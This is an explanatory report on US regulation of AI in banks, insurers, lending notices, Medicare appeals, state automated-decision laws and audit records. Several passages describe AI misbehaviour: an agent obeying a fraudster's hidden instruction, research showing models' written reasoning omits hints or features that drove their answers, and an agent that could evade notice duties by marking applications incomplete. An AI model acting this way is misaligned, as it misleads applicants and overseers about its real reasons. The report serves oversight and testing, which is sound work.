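The OCC's safety and soundness standards, in 12 CFR Part 30, cover internal controls, information systems, loan documentation and underwriting, among other things. If a bank doesn't meet them, the OCC can require a written plan to correct the problem, and can issue an order if the bank doesn't submit an acceptable plan or carry it out.

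The OCC has recently narrowed how its staff use these powers. According to Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus*, the agency's revised enforcement manual does not treat failure to meet the Part 30 standards as in itself a violation of law, though the same conduct may justify action on other grounds. Under new procedures, *matters requiring attention*, the written findings directing a bank's management to correct a problem, must also meet a regulatory standard, take account of financial risk, and rest on objective facts and sound reasoning.

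An examiner who finds an untested payment agent would therefore have to explain what financial harm it could do. This protects banks from examiners who simply prefer more paperwork. It also makes it harder for examiners to intervene before a loss, when testing would be most useful, particularly if the agent is new and there is little evidence of how it fails.

Home valuation is one area where a binding rule requires model testing. Under a 2024 rule in effect since October 2025, mortgage lenders that use automated valuation models must adopt controls designed to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, prevent data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest and comply with nondiscrimination laws. They must also test random samples. The rule applies to any computerized model that lenders use for these valuations, so a lender that switches to generative AI must still comply. Regulators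 can thus base a testing requirement on what a model does, without first deciding which technologies are too new to cover.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

In May 2026 the OCC warned that AI was making fraud and cyberattacks against banks easier. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) interpreted the warning as a sign that guidance on banks' own use of AI would follow. The OCC issued its "super intelligence" framework on November 4 and says it is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 excludes.

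Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an AI agent makes bad loans, AI has increased the bank's credit risk, and the bank should manage that risk through its ordinary controls. The bank also need not define a separate *risk appetite* (a statement of how much risk its board will accept) for AI. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved the text.

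#### Consequences before sophistication

The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Banks may classify each use by those consequences, by how much *agency* (power to act) the bank has given the software, and by the degree of human oversight. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

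That simple agent would not count as a model under SR 26-2 because it follows fixed rules. Under the older approach, a bank could have spent months validating a complicated forecast that few people used, while giving no such review to a short script with access to the payment system. Under the new principle, the bank would focus on the script.

A system's sophistication still affects how it fails. A tester can predict what a simple agent will do by reading its rules, but an agent built on a language model may handle 10,000 messages correctly and then follow an instruction a fraudster has hidden in the next one. The framework partly allows for this. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors in classifying a use, and reports that banks may adapt their testing for systems that can give different answers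 to the same question. The consequences of a use are a sensible basis for deciding how much control a bank needs, as long as the technology still determines which tests the bank runs.

#### Six pillars and sixteen components

The framework groups its sixteen components under six "pillars". Human controls and cybersecurity each appear under two of them.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
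|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | Human controls (in the loop and on the loop); model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; the same human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
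| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps operating | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Suppose a bank wants an agent to handle disputed card charges. The agent would read a customer's complaint, look up the purchase and decide whether to credit the account while the bank investigates. Under the purpose pillar, the bank might record that the agent may view card transactions and issue credits of up to $100, but may not close accounts or change addresses. It might also record who can start the agent and when a person must take over.

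To assess the risk, the bank would consider how easily it could reverse a mistake, how much a customer could lose, how sensitive the data are and which other systems depend on the agent. If the agent handles 3,000 disputes a day, wrongful credits could cost at most $300,000 a day, and the bank could recover some of that. Wrongful refusals might cost the bank nothing at first but leave customers short of money for rent, so the bank would underestimate the risk if it measured only its own losses.

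For control and oversight, the bank would restrict the agent's access to other systems, make a named executive and manager accountable for the agent, and set thresholds that trigger a review. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time would still make three mistakes a day here, and wrongly refusing a customer whose card thieves have emptied would do more harm than a mistake over a $5 credit.

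Under the resilience pillar, the bank might test whether it can suspend the agent and have staff handle the disputes instead. If it has reassigned everyone who used to do that work, suspending the agent will stop its errors but also leave nobody to handle disputes. The pillar also covers outside AI agents that reach the bank through its customer channels.

#### Two forms of human control

The OCC includes both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight. Morrison Foerster reports that the choice between them may depend on the possible consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume of the AI's use. For example, a bank might require a person to approve each credit above $100 and let an AI agent issue smaller ones under supervision.

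The supervisor must have the authority and the practical ability to intervene. At 3,000 disputes a day, the agent handles about 125 an hour, so a fault that goes unnoticed for an hour could cost up to $12,500 at $100 per credit. If the agent could issue credits of $10,000, the same hour could cost $1.25 million, which would give the bank good reason to require prior approval. High volume makes it expensive for people to approve everything, but it also means an unnoticed fault affects more disputes per hour. Banks can often resolve this conflict by lowering the limit on each action.

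#### Auditability and risk tiers

Documentation and auditability belong to the assurance pillar because examiners need evidence that controls keep working after launch. If a bank caps credits at $100, a log of each time the agent tried to issue $150 and the system blocked it is evidence that the cap works, while the written policy shows only what the bank intended. If the bank also recorded the agent's version and the reason for each credit, an auditor could pick a dispute from six months earlier and work out what happened.

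Detailed logs can conflict with privacy, which is another of the sixteen components. Data governance may extend to prompts, outputs and logs. A complaint about a card charge can reveal a customer's illness or divorce, so the bank has to decide how long it needs the full text and who may read it. Keeping everything indefinitely would help auditors but expose more customer data if the logs were stolen.

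The framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, which banks do not have to adopt. Under its main principle, an internal drafting assistant would rank low, the $100 dispute agent higher, and an agent that could send large payments without approval higher still. Tiers help a bank spend less effort on the drafting assistant than on the payment agent. A tier can become misleading if the bank gradually gives an agent more access, so the bank should reassess it after any material change.

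### Whether the documents leave banks guessing

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI. The framework also offers few standards for such an assessment, since it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

An American Banker opinion article on SR 26-2 accepts that the old guidance did not suit language models, but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. According to the article, examiners would still ask how a bank tests and challenges its agents, and the bank would have to answer without knowing what would satisfy them. The article's particular concern is groups of agents, in which one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. It suggests that a bank should be able to name, without making a phone call,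 the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes.

The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, classed SR 11-7 as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. It infers that the guidance carried full supervisory weight whatever its label. That inference goes too far, because the act, which requires agencies to send certain documents to Congress, defines "rule" broadly enough to include documents that bind nobody. The article argues more convincingly that, in practice, a bank will hesitate to ignore a document its examiners have read.

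The agencies argue for flexibility on the grounds that banks differ and the technology changes quickly. SR 26-2 says that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another. In its news release on the guidance, the OCC (2026) said it wanted to reduce unnecessary burden and promote risk-based examinations. The OCC calls the November framework a "living document" and plans to update it regularly. In April the agencies also said they would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents. The American Bankers Association, a trade group, welcomed the April guidance as leaving room for responsible innovation.

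Flexibility makes sense for the details of testing, where a rule written in 2026 might be out of date by 2027. The case for it is weaker for a few basic controls that do not depend on the technology. Regulators could require every agent that can move customers' money to have a named owner, a spending limit and a tested way to stop it, and such a rule would probably remain useful as the technology changes. The November framework includes these controls, but only as considerations for examiners. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried about the lack of rules. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners already have tools to make sure that these systems operate safely.

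*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. State-supervised banks also have a federal supervisor other than the OCC, so the OCC's framework does not bind that supervisor's examiners. Two banks with the same AI agent but different charters could therefore face different questions.

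### The written AI program for insurers

State insurance regulators have gone further than the bank agencies in asking companies to document how they control AI. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. About half the states have since issued it, some with changes.

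Under the bulletin, each insurer should maintain a written program for AI systems that make or support regulated decisions, from marketing and pricing to claims and fraud detection. The program should make senior managers responsible for AI and accountable to the board. It should describe how the company keeps an inventory of its models, checks its data, tests for errors and bias, and monitors for declining performance. Before using a vendor's system, the insurer should investigate it and, where appropriate, seek contract terms that let the insurer audit the vendor and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators.

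Unlike SR 26-2, the bulletin covers generative AI. It also focuses on harm to customers that would violate insurance law, whereas the bank guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences. An insurer may adjust its controls to the type of decision, the possible harm to consumers and how much people take part in the final decision, so a program that suggests wording for a letter needs less control than one that decides whether to pay a claim for a burned-down house.

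A bulletin is only guidance, but state examination laws give insurance commissioners strong powers to demand records. The bulletin tells insurers to expect requests for the written program, model inventories, test results, data sources and vendor contracts. Lacking a written program is not necessarily illegal, but refusing to hand over records that an examiner is entitled to see probably is. An insurer that has not kept its test results will also find it hard to show that a model's results are fair to customers.

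### Testing for unfair discrimination in Colorado and New York

A 2021 Colorado statute bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on that data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or other protected traits. Outside data can include credit scores, shopping habits and education. The statute is separate from the state's general AI Act, which the legislature replaced in May 2026.

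Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1 has been binding on life insurers since November 2023 and on private auto and health insurers since October 2025. It requires them to have a governance framework with board oversight, keep an inventory of the data and models covered, and describe their testing for unfair discrimination, including the methods, the results and how they responded to the results.

A draft regulation that Colorado published in September 2023 would require life insurers to test whether approval rates differ by race. Insurers generally do not record applicants' race, so they would estimate it from names and addresses. They would then compare approval rates after accounting for certain other differences between applicants. If a gap was statistically significant and reached five percentage points, the insurer would have to investigate whether its outside data contributed to it.

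Suppose an insurer approves 88% of white applicants and 81% of comparable Black applicants. Under the draft, the seven-point gap would require further investigation if it is statistically significant, but it would not prove unfair discrimination. The investigation might find that data on applicants' shopping habits accounts for most of the gap but adds little to the prediction of how long people live, which would be a strong reason to stop using it.

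New York's insurance regulator issued Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024 as guidance on existing law. It covers underwriting and pricing. The letter says an insurer should first test whether its AI or outside data has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it finds one, the insurer should look for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the difference, and change the system if there isn't one. Even if it has such a reason, it should search for an alternative that meets its business needs with less effect on the group. It should test before putting the system into use, regularly afterward and whenever it makes a material change.

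The letter suggests several measures without setting a limit for any of them, and the same results can look quite different depending on the measure. In the example, the *adverse impact ratio*, which divides one group's approval rate by the other's, is 81/88, or 0.92. That looks mild because employment regulators have traditionally treated ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the odds of denial are about 1.7 times as high for Black applicants (19 to 81) as for white applicants (12 to 88). With a fixed threshold like the one in Colorado's draft, insurers know in advance which results need attention. New York's approach suits a wider range of products, but it lets an insurer emphasize whichever measure looks best unless the insurer chooses one before seeing the results.

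These tests catch errors that people reviewing single cases would probably miss. An underwriter who reads one rejected applicant's file may find every reason plausible and have no way of knowing that the same reasons exclude one group far more often than another.

### The NAIC's evaluation tool

In 2026 twelve states began piloting an evaluation tool that the NAIC developed to help examiners find out which of an insurer's AI systems deserve close examination. In the first of its four parts, the insurer reports how much it uses AI in each area of its business. In the second, it describes how it governs those systems. In the last two, it provides details of its high-risk systems and the data that go into them. A regulator can stop after the first part if the company uses AI only to sort its mail, or request all four if AI sets premiums and rejects claims.

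Insurers complained that the tool could duplicate existing examinations and expose trade secrets. The complaint about duplication is stronger where a company operates in many states and each state asks for its own version of the same information. A common form should reduce that burden if states agree to share the answers. Insurers also fill in the form themselves, so they know what the examiner has asked for and can assemble the evidence, whereas a bank under the OCC's framework has to guess which of the sixteen components its examiner will raise.

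## Reasons for a decision and the right to contest it

A bank validates its car-loan model by checking how well it predicts defaults across thousands of borrowers, but an applicant the bank refuses needs to know what counted against her and whether the bank had its facts right. Federal credit law entitles her to the reasons, but not to have a person reconsider the refusal. Medicare's appeal rules give patients a human reviewer. California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions also provide for human review, with many exceptions, and businesses must follow them from January 1, 2027.

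### The notice after a refusal

Under 12 CFR 1002.9, the part of Regulation B that implements the notice requirement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a refusal must include the action taken, the lender's name and address, a statement of the act's ban on discrimination, the name of the federal agency that oversees the lender, and the specific reasons. Instead of giving the reasons, the lender may tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender must send them within 30 days.

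The lender must give the principal reasons for its decision. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the rule also requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2023).

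CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* otherwise gives lenders a fairly free hand. They may use any words that describe the action they took. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it lets a lender name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it hurt the applicant. A notice can therefore be accurate without making clear what the applicant should change.

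An AI agent that screens applications could reduce the number of adverse action notices by treating weak applications as incomplete. If the lender asks for a missing document and the applicant never replies, it doesn't have to give her reasons, though it must keep the file, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. But if the lender already has enough information to decide and refuses her, it must give her reasons, as it would any other applicant.

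A lender that relied even partly on a consumer report must also give the notice in section 615(a) of the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). The notice must name the company that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, the notice must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011) explains that some of Regulation B's model forms combine the two notices. The lender still cannot use the same list of reasons for both, because the factors behind a credit bureau's score explain only the score, and the lender may have refused the loan because of the applicant's income or the age of the car.

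An applicant's rights also depend on where a record came from, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out for rental history. If a screening company supplied the history in a consumer report, the lender must name that company. If the landlord supplied it directly, the lender only has to tell the applicant that she may ask what kind of information it relied on. An agent that collects records from many places therefore has to note the source of each one so that the lender knows which notice to send.

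### What the CFPB withdrew and what still binds lenders

The CFPB explained how these duties apply to AI in two guidance circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it said a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex to interpret. In a footnote, it warned that many explanation methods only approximate a model, so a lender that uses one must be able to check the method's accuracy. Under CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender may not simply tick the closest reason on Regulation B's sample forms if none of the listed reasons is accurate. If it cuts a customer's credit limit because of what she buys, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

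The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day under a general policy of not issuing guidance. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the agency did not question the content of any of them.

Withdrawing the circulars left Regulation B and its commentary in place, and most of the circulars' conclusions follow from those texts. For example, if the model lowered an applicant's score because of her shopping, a notice that gives "insufficient income" as the reason does not describe a factor the lender scored. The circulars' advice on how much detail to give is less firmly supported, because lenders and consumers can reasonably disagree about what "specific" means.

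According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule of April 22, 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a neutral lending policy could break the law if it disadvantaged a protected group. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on July 21, according to NCLC. None of these changes alters the adverse action notice. If anything, the notice now matters more, because under the federal rule an applicant who suspects discrimination must show that the lender treated her differently because of a protected trait, and the stated reasons may be her only evidence at first.

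*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a "Circular 2026-03" on complex algorithms, dated May 5, 2026. Liput has probably confused it with Circular 2022-03, which closely matches it in number and content. The article's advice to document how a model's outputs become stated reasons is still sound, because a lender would need that record to show that its reasons were accurate.

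### Ranking the reasons behind an additive score

Suppose a lender adds up points for four inputs and approves anyone with at least 170. To choose the reasons for the notice to an applicant who gets 133, the lender compares her points on each input with the average for a reference group. Under the commentary, the lender can use either applicants at or slightly above the passing score or all applicants as the reference group. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

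| Input | Applicant | Average near passing score | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 48 | 62 | 14 | 70 | 22 |
| Debt relative to income | 35 | 45 | 10 | 48 | 13 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 38 | 18 | 32 | 12 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 30 | 0 | 34 | 4 |
| Total | 133 | 175 | 42 | 184 | 51 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, she lost the most points on length of credit history (18), followed by payment history (14) and debt (10). Compared with all applicants, she lost the most on payment history (22), followed by debt (13) and length of credit history (12). A lender that gives two reasons would list "length of credit history" and "payment history" under the first method, but "payment history" and "debt relative to income" under the second.

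The difference matters to her because she may be able to pay down a debt within months but can only wait for her credit history to lengthen. The first method still seems better because it compares her with people who narrowly qualified for the loan. A lender should choose its method in advance. Choosing case by case would let it leave out reasons it would rather not state, and the commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason.

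### Models whose inputs interact

Subtraction works for this score because each input adds the same points whatever the others are. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a model might estimate these chances of default:

- low debt and a long time in the same job: 4%
- high debt only: 6%
- a new job only: 5%
- high debt and a new job: 13%

The bank refuses anyone above 8%, so it refuses an applicant who has both high debt and a new job. If we start from the safest applicant and change debt first, debt adds 2 percentage points and the new job then adds 7. If we change the job first, the new job adds only 1 point and debt then adds 8.

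The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such joint effects in 1953, originally for sharing the gains among players who cooperate in a game. An input's *Shapley value* is its average contribution over every order in which the inputs could change from the reference values to the applicant's:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The second bracket is the change in output when input i switches from its reference value to the applicant's value after the inputs in S have switched. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which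 exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Two inputs have two possible orders, weighted equally, so debt gets (2 + 8)/2 = 5 percentage points and the new job gets (7 + 1)/2 = 4. Together they make up the 9 points between 4% and 13%. For an additive score, every order gives the same answer, so the formula reduces to the subtraction in the table. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million possible groups of inputs, so software usually estimates the values.

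The answer again depends on the reference. If the bank compares the applicant with recent graduates who have low debt and new jobs, the reference risk is 5%. Her job is as new as theirs, so it gets zero and debt gets all 8 points. If the bank compares her with people who have high debt but have been in their jobs for years, the reference risk is 6%, debt gets zero and the new job gets all 7 points. So the stated reason for the same refusal by the same model can be "high debt", "new job" or both.

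More computing power would not solve this, because any explanation of why the bank refused her implies a comparison with someone it would have approved. When inputs usually move together, the method may also test the model on combinations that hardly exist, such as a very low income with a very large mortgage, where the output means little.

The commentary does not specify a reference for models of this kind. A bank can check its ranked reasons by changing one input at a time and running the model again. In the example, lower debt would reduce the applicant's risk to 5%, and a longer time in her job would reduce it to 6%. Either change would have got her the loan, so the notice should give both reasons.

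### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model that refuses an application can also write the reasons for the refusal. To test whether such reasons match what drove an answer, researchers add something to the input that changes the answer, then check whether the written reasoning includes it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning included the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek's R1.

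In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested more complicated hints and got much better results. When a model had to work through a hint in writing to use it, its reasoning almost always showed that it had done so. Both experiments used models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may disclose more. But the contrast suggests that a long calculation is likely to leave a trace in a model's reasoning, while the influence of an applicant's name or writing style is harder to detect because it can affect the decision without any written step.

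*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin et al., 2026) tested decisions closer to real lending. The researchers had language models decide on job candidates, loan applications and university admissions, and varied one feature of the file at a time. Features such as the formality of the writing changed some decisions without appearing in the models' stated justifications.

Loan officers can also be wrong about their own reasons, and Regulation B has never required proof of what a loan officer was thinking. But a lender can rerun a model on an altered file, which it cannot do with a loan officer's judgment. If an agent refuses 500 people for "insufficient income", the lender can raise the income in each file, change nothing else and rerun the agent. If the agent still refuses 450 of them, income seldom decided the outcome, and the notices probably left out something important.

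An agent that writes its own notices should therefore not be the only source of the reasons in them. In a safer design, a scoring model with known inputs makes the decision, ordinary code ranks the reasons, and the language model only puts them into plain English. The lender can then compare each notice with the ranked list.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. Attorney General Andrea Campbell alleged that one of Earnest's models had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The company had also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

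According to the state, Earnest had not tested its models for unfair results, and some of its denial notices did not give accurate reasons. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing, but agreed to adopt written policies for its use of AI, test its models and report to the attorney general.

The case shows how accurate notices can help uncover a questionable factor. An applicant who is told that her college's default rate counted against her can challenge that factor, but if the notice cited only "credit history", she would look for the problem in the wrong place. The 2026 change to Regulation B weakens the federal basis for a claim about unequal effects, but not the state's claims under its own law or the duty to give accurate reasons. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether Massachusetts had interpreted the law correctly.

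### Disputing a credit report

Suppose the applicant with 133 points orders her credit report and finds a missed payment that belongs to someone else. Under the FCRA she can dispute it with the credit bureau for free. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, or 45 if she sends more information in the meantime. It must pass the dispute to the company that reported the payment, and correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify. If the dispute fails, she can add a short statement to her file.

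The FCRA requires a reasonable investigation but does not require a person to conduct it, and credit bureaus already send many disputes to creditors as standardized electronic codes. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a bureau may have to do more than repeat what the creditor tells it. An AI agent that reads the applicant's bank statements could investigate better than a clerk who picks a code from a menu, but an agent that only gets automated confirmation of the creditor's own record would add nothing. The CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on reasonable investigations, but the statutory duty remains.

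If the bureau deletes the missed payment, her payment history score might rise from 48 points to 90, which would bring her total to 175 and qualify her for the loan. The lender does not have to reopen her old application, so she would have to apply again. The dispute procedure corrects the data, and the same software can then make the new decision.

### A new physician for a Medicare appeal

A Medicare Advantage appeal reopens the decision itself. The patient with the broken hip has 65 days from the date of the denial notice to ask her plan to reconsider. Under 42 CFR 422.590, the plan must give the case to someone who was not involved in the first decision. If the plan refused the stay as medically unnecessary, that person must be a physician with expertise appropriate to the service, although another qualified health professional may review the initial denial before the plan issues it.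 The plan has 30 days to decide, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm her health. If the physician upholds the refusal, the plan must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient does not ask.

If the plan approved the stay but then decides to end it, she can instead file a fast-track appeal with an outside organization that reviews the quality of care for Medicare patients.

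These rules require the second reviewer to be independent of the first, but not of the software. If both physicians read the same AI-written summary and see the same predicted discharge date, the second may well repeat the first one's mistake. A plan could reduce that risk by showing the second physician the software's output only after that physician has formed a view from the chart.

### California's definition of human involvement

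California's rules, issued under the state's consumer privacy act, apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human judgment in a significant decision. Such decisions include those on loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. A system falls outside the rules if a person is sufficiently involved in each decision. That person must:

- know how to interpret and use the system's output
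- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

A loan officer who sees "decline" on a screen and clicks "confirm" does not meet the second condition. If nobody meets all three conditions, the business must tell consumers about the system in advance, explain on request how it used the system to reach a decision, and generally let them opt out. It need not offer an opt-out if consumers can appeal to a qualified person with the power to overturn the decision.

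### Colorado's law from January 2027

Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. The bill covers software whose output is more than a minor factor in an important decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking applicants.

Colorado's law covers systems that only advise a person. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls Colorado's and California's thresholds "vastly different". If a lender has a well-informed loan officer reconsider every recommendation, its system may fall outside California's rules, but Colorado's law will still apply if the recommendations affect who gets a loan.

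After an adverse outcome, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain how the consumer can learn more about the software and the data it used, correct factual errors and ask for human review. The statute requires a reviewer who has the training and authority to change the decision, knows the main factors behind the output, considers the available relevant primary evidence, and "does not default to the system output".

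The requirement to consider primary evidence may be the most useful. A reviewer who checks an applicant's pay stubs can see that an agent entered annual income as monthly income, an error that can't be detected from the agent's summary alone. The rule against defaulting to the output is harder to enforce, because a reviewer may agree with the software 98% of the time out of carelessness or because the software is usually right.

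A company must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". For a $300 loan, an hour of a reviewer's time could cost more than the lender would earn. Colorado's Department of Law has since adopted rules that specify when a company may decline a request for review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

The same rules expressly apply to loan servicing and debt collection. They protect borrowers whom ECOA's notice requirement often leaves out, because Regulation B generally does not treat action on a delinquent account as adverse action. If an AI agent refuses a payment plan to a borrower who is two months behind, the borrower may have rights in Colorado that she lacks under federal law.

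Lenders can use a single notice for both federal and Colorado law only if it also meets Colorado's requirements. An ordinary federal notice usually omits the software's role and the right to human review, but Colorado's statute lets the lender add a brief statement covering both. The state's August draft rules also required the principal reasons for an adverse outcome and did not accept generic references to "internal policies", according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. A lender that already ranks its reasons properly for Regulation B would have had little trouble meeting that requirement.

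### Exemptions and enforcement

California's privacy act does not cover personal information subject to federal financial privacy law, nor most medical information that federal or state health privacy laws protect. Its automated-decision rules therefore don't apply to most of a bank's decisions on personal loans, although they can apply when the bank uses AI to choose among job applicants. Colorado's act covers some of the data that California exempts (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), and it has no general exemption for banks.

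It does exempt much of insurance and health care:

- **Insurers** subject to the state's 2021 law on outside data and algorithms count as compliant for their insurance business, but not for their hiring.
- **Health plans, hospitals and doctors** that federal health privacy law covers are exempt from most of the act, except in employment decisions. A provider must be operating from a location in Colorado to qualify. Those that are exempt must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technology, and make further disclosures if software decides who gets financial assistance.
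- **Medical devices** under FDA oversight are also exempt from most of it.

A Coloradan whose health plan refuses to pay for surgery must therefore rely on insurance appeals, not on the new right to human review.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act's notice and review duties. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation that the attorney general considers curable, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses would have too little time between the final rules and January 1. The attorney general had said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this doesn't bind future enforcement. The timing complaint is reasonable, although the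 legislature set the date, not the attorney general.

Under ECOA, an applicant can sue a lender over a vague or false notice. If a Colorado lender gives her accurate reasons but wrongly refuses to have a person review her application, however, her only recourse under the state's new act is to complain to the attorney general.

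## Records and audit trails

An applicant who disputes a lender's reasons for refusing her a loan depends on the records the lender kept. If an AI agent read her bank statements in March and the lender deleted them in April, nobody can check in June whether "insufficient income" was accurate. Each sector has its own rules on which records a firm must keep, in what form and for how long. Most of these rules predate AI agents, and they cover the results of an agent's work much better than the steps that led to them.

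### What a record has to show

The sector rules have much in common, though no federal statute defines an adequate record for every sector. An examiner should be able to tell from the record what the firm did and when, who was responsible, and what information the firm used. The firm must also be able to find the record and show that nobody has secretly changed it. A brokerage firm's order ticket, for example, shows the account, the terms of the order, the times the firm received and entered the order, and the execution price. It omits the customer's reason for selling, which the SEC doesn't require.

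In SEC and FDA rules, "audit trail" usually means the history of changes to a record, such as who altered the price on an order ticket and when. The term does not cover what an AI agent did before it created the ticket. A firm can therefore have a complete audit trail by the regulators' definition without knowing which documents its agent read.

| Rule | What the firm must keep | Form | Minimum period |
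|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 (brokers) | Order tickets, business communications, ledgers and many other records | If electronic, unalterable storage or an audit trail that allows re-creation of the original | Three years for order tickets and communications, six for ledgers; easily accessible for the first two |
| Regulation B, 12 CFR 1002.12 (lenders) | Application, information used to evaluate it, notice and reasons | Original or accurate copy | 25 months after notice of the decision; generally 12 for business credit |
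| 21 CFR Part 11, with the drug manufacturing rules | Batch records and the history of changes to them | Secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail | Usually one year past the batch's expiration date; the trail lasts as long as the record |
| HIPAA audit controls, 45 CFR 164.312(b) (health care) | Activity in systems that hold electronic patient information | Any mechanism that records activity and lets staff examine it | None stated for raw logs; six years for required documentation |
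| Medicare Advantage, 42 CFR 422.504(d) | Records that let CMS audit the plan's finances and evaluate its services | No particular format | 10 years |

HIPAA is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, the main federal law on the privacy of medical records.

These retention periods are minimums. LegalFix's *Record retention*, a copy of the Federal Reserve's parallel version of Regulation B, starts the 25-month period on the date the lender notifies the applicant. An applicant has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender that deletes its files after 25 months may have to defend a decision it can no longer reconstruct.

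CFPB's *Record retention* also allows a lender to keep information it must not use, if the lender didn't ask for it, such as a remark about the applicant's religion in a letter. A full log of an agent's inputs would show that the agent had read the remark. That might help a plaintiff, but it would also let the lender rerun the application without the remark to see whether the decision changed.

### Rule 17a-4: unalterable storage or a history of changes

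Rule 17a-3 lists the records that a brokerage firm must create, and Rule 17a-4 governs how the firm keeps them. In the Federal Register (1997), the SEC allowed firms to use optical disks that nobody could rewrite or erase, a format known as WORM ("write once, read many"). Today a firm can meet the same standard with a storage service that prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before its retention period ends.

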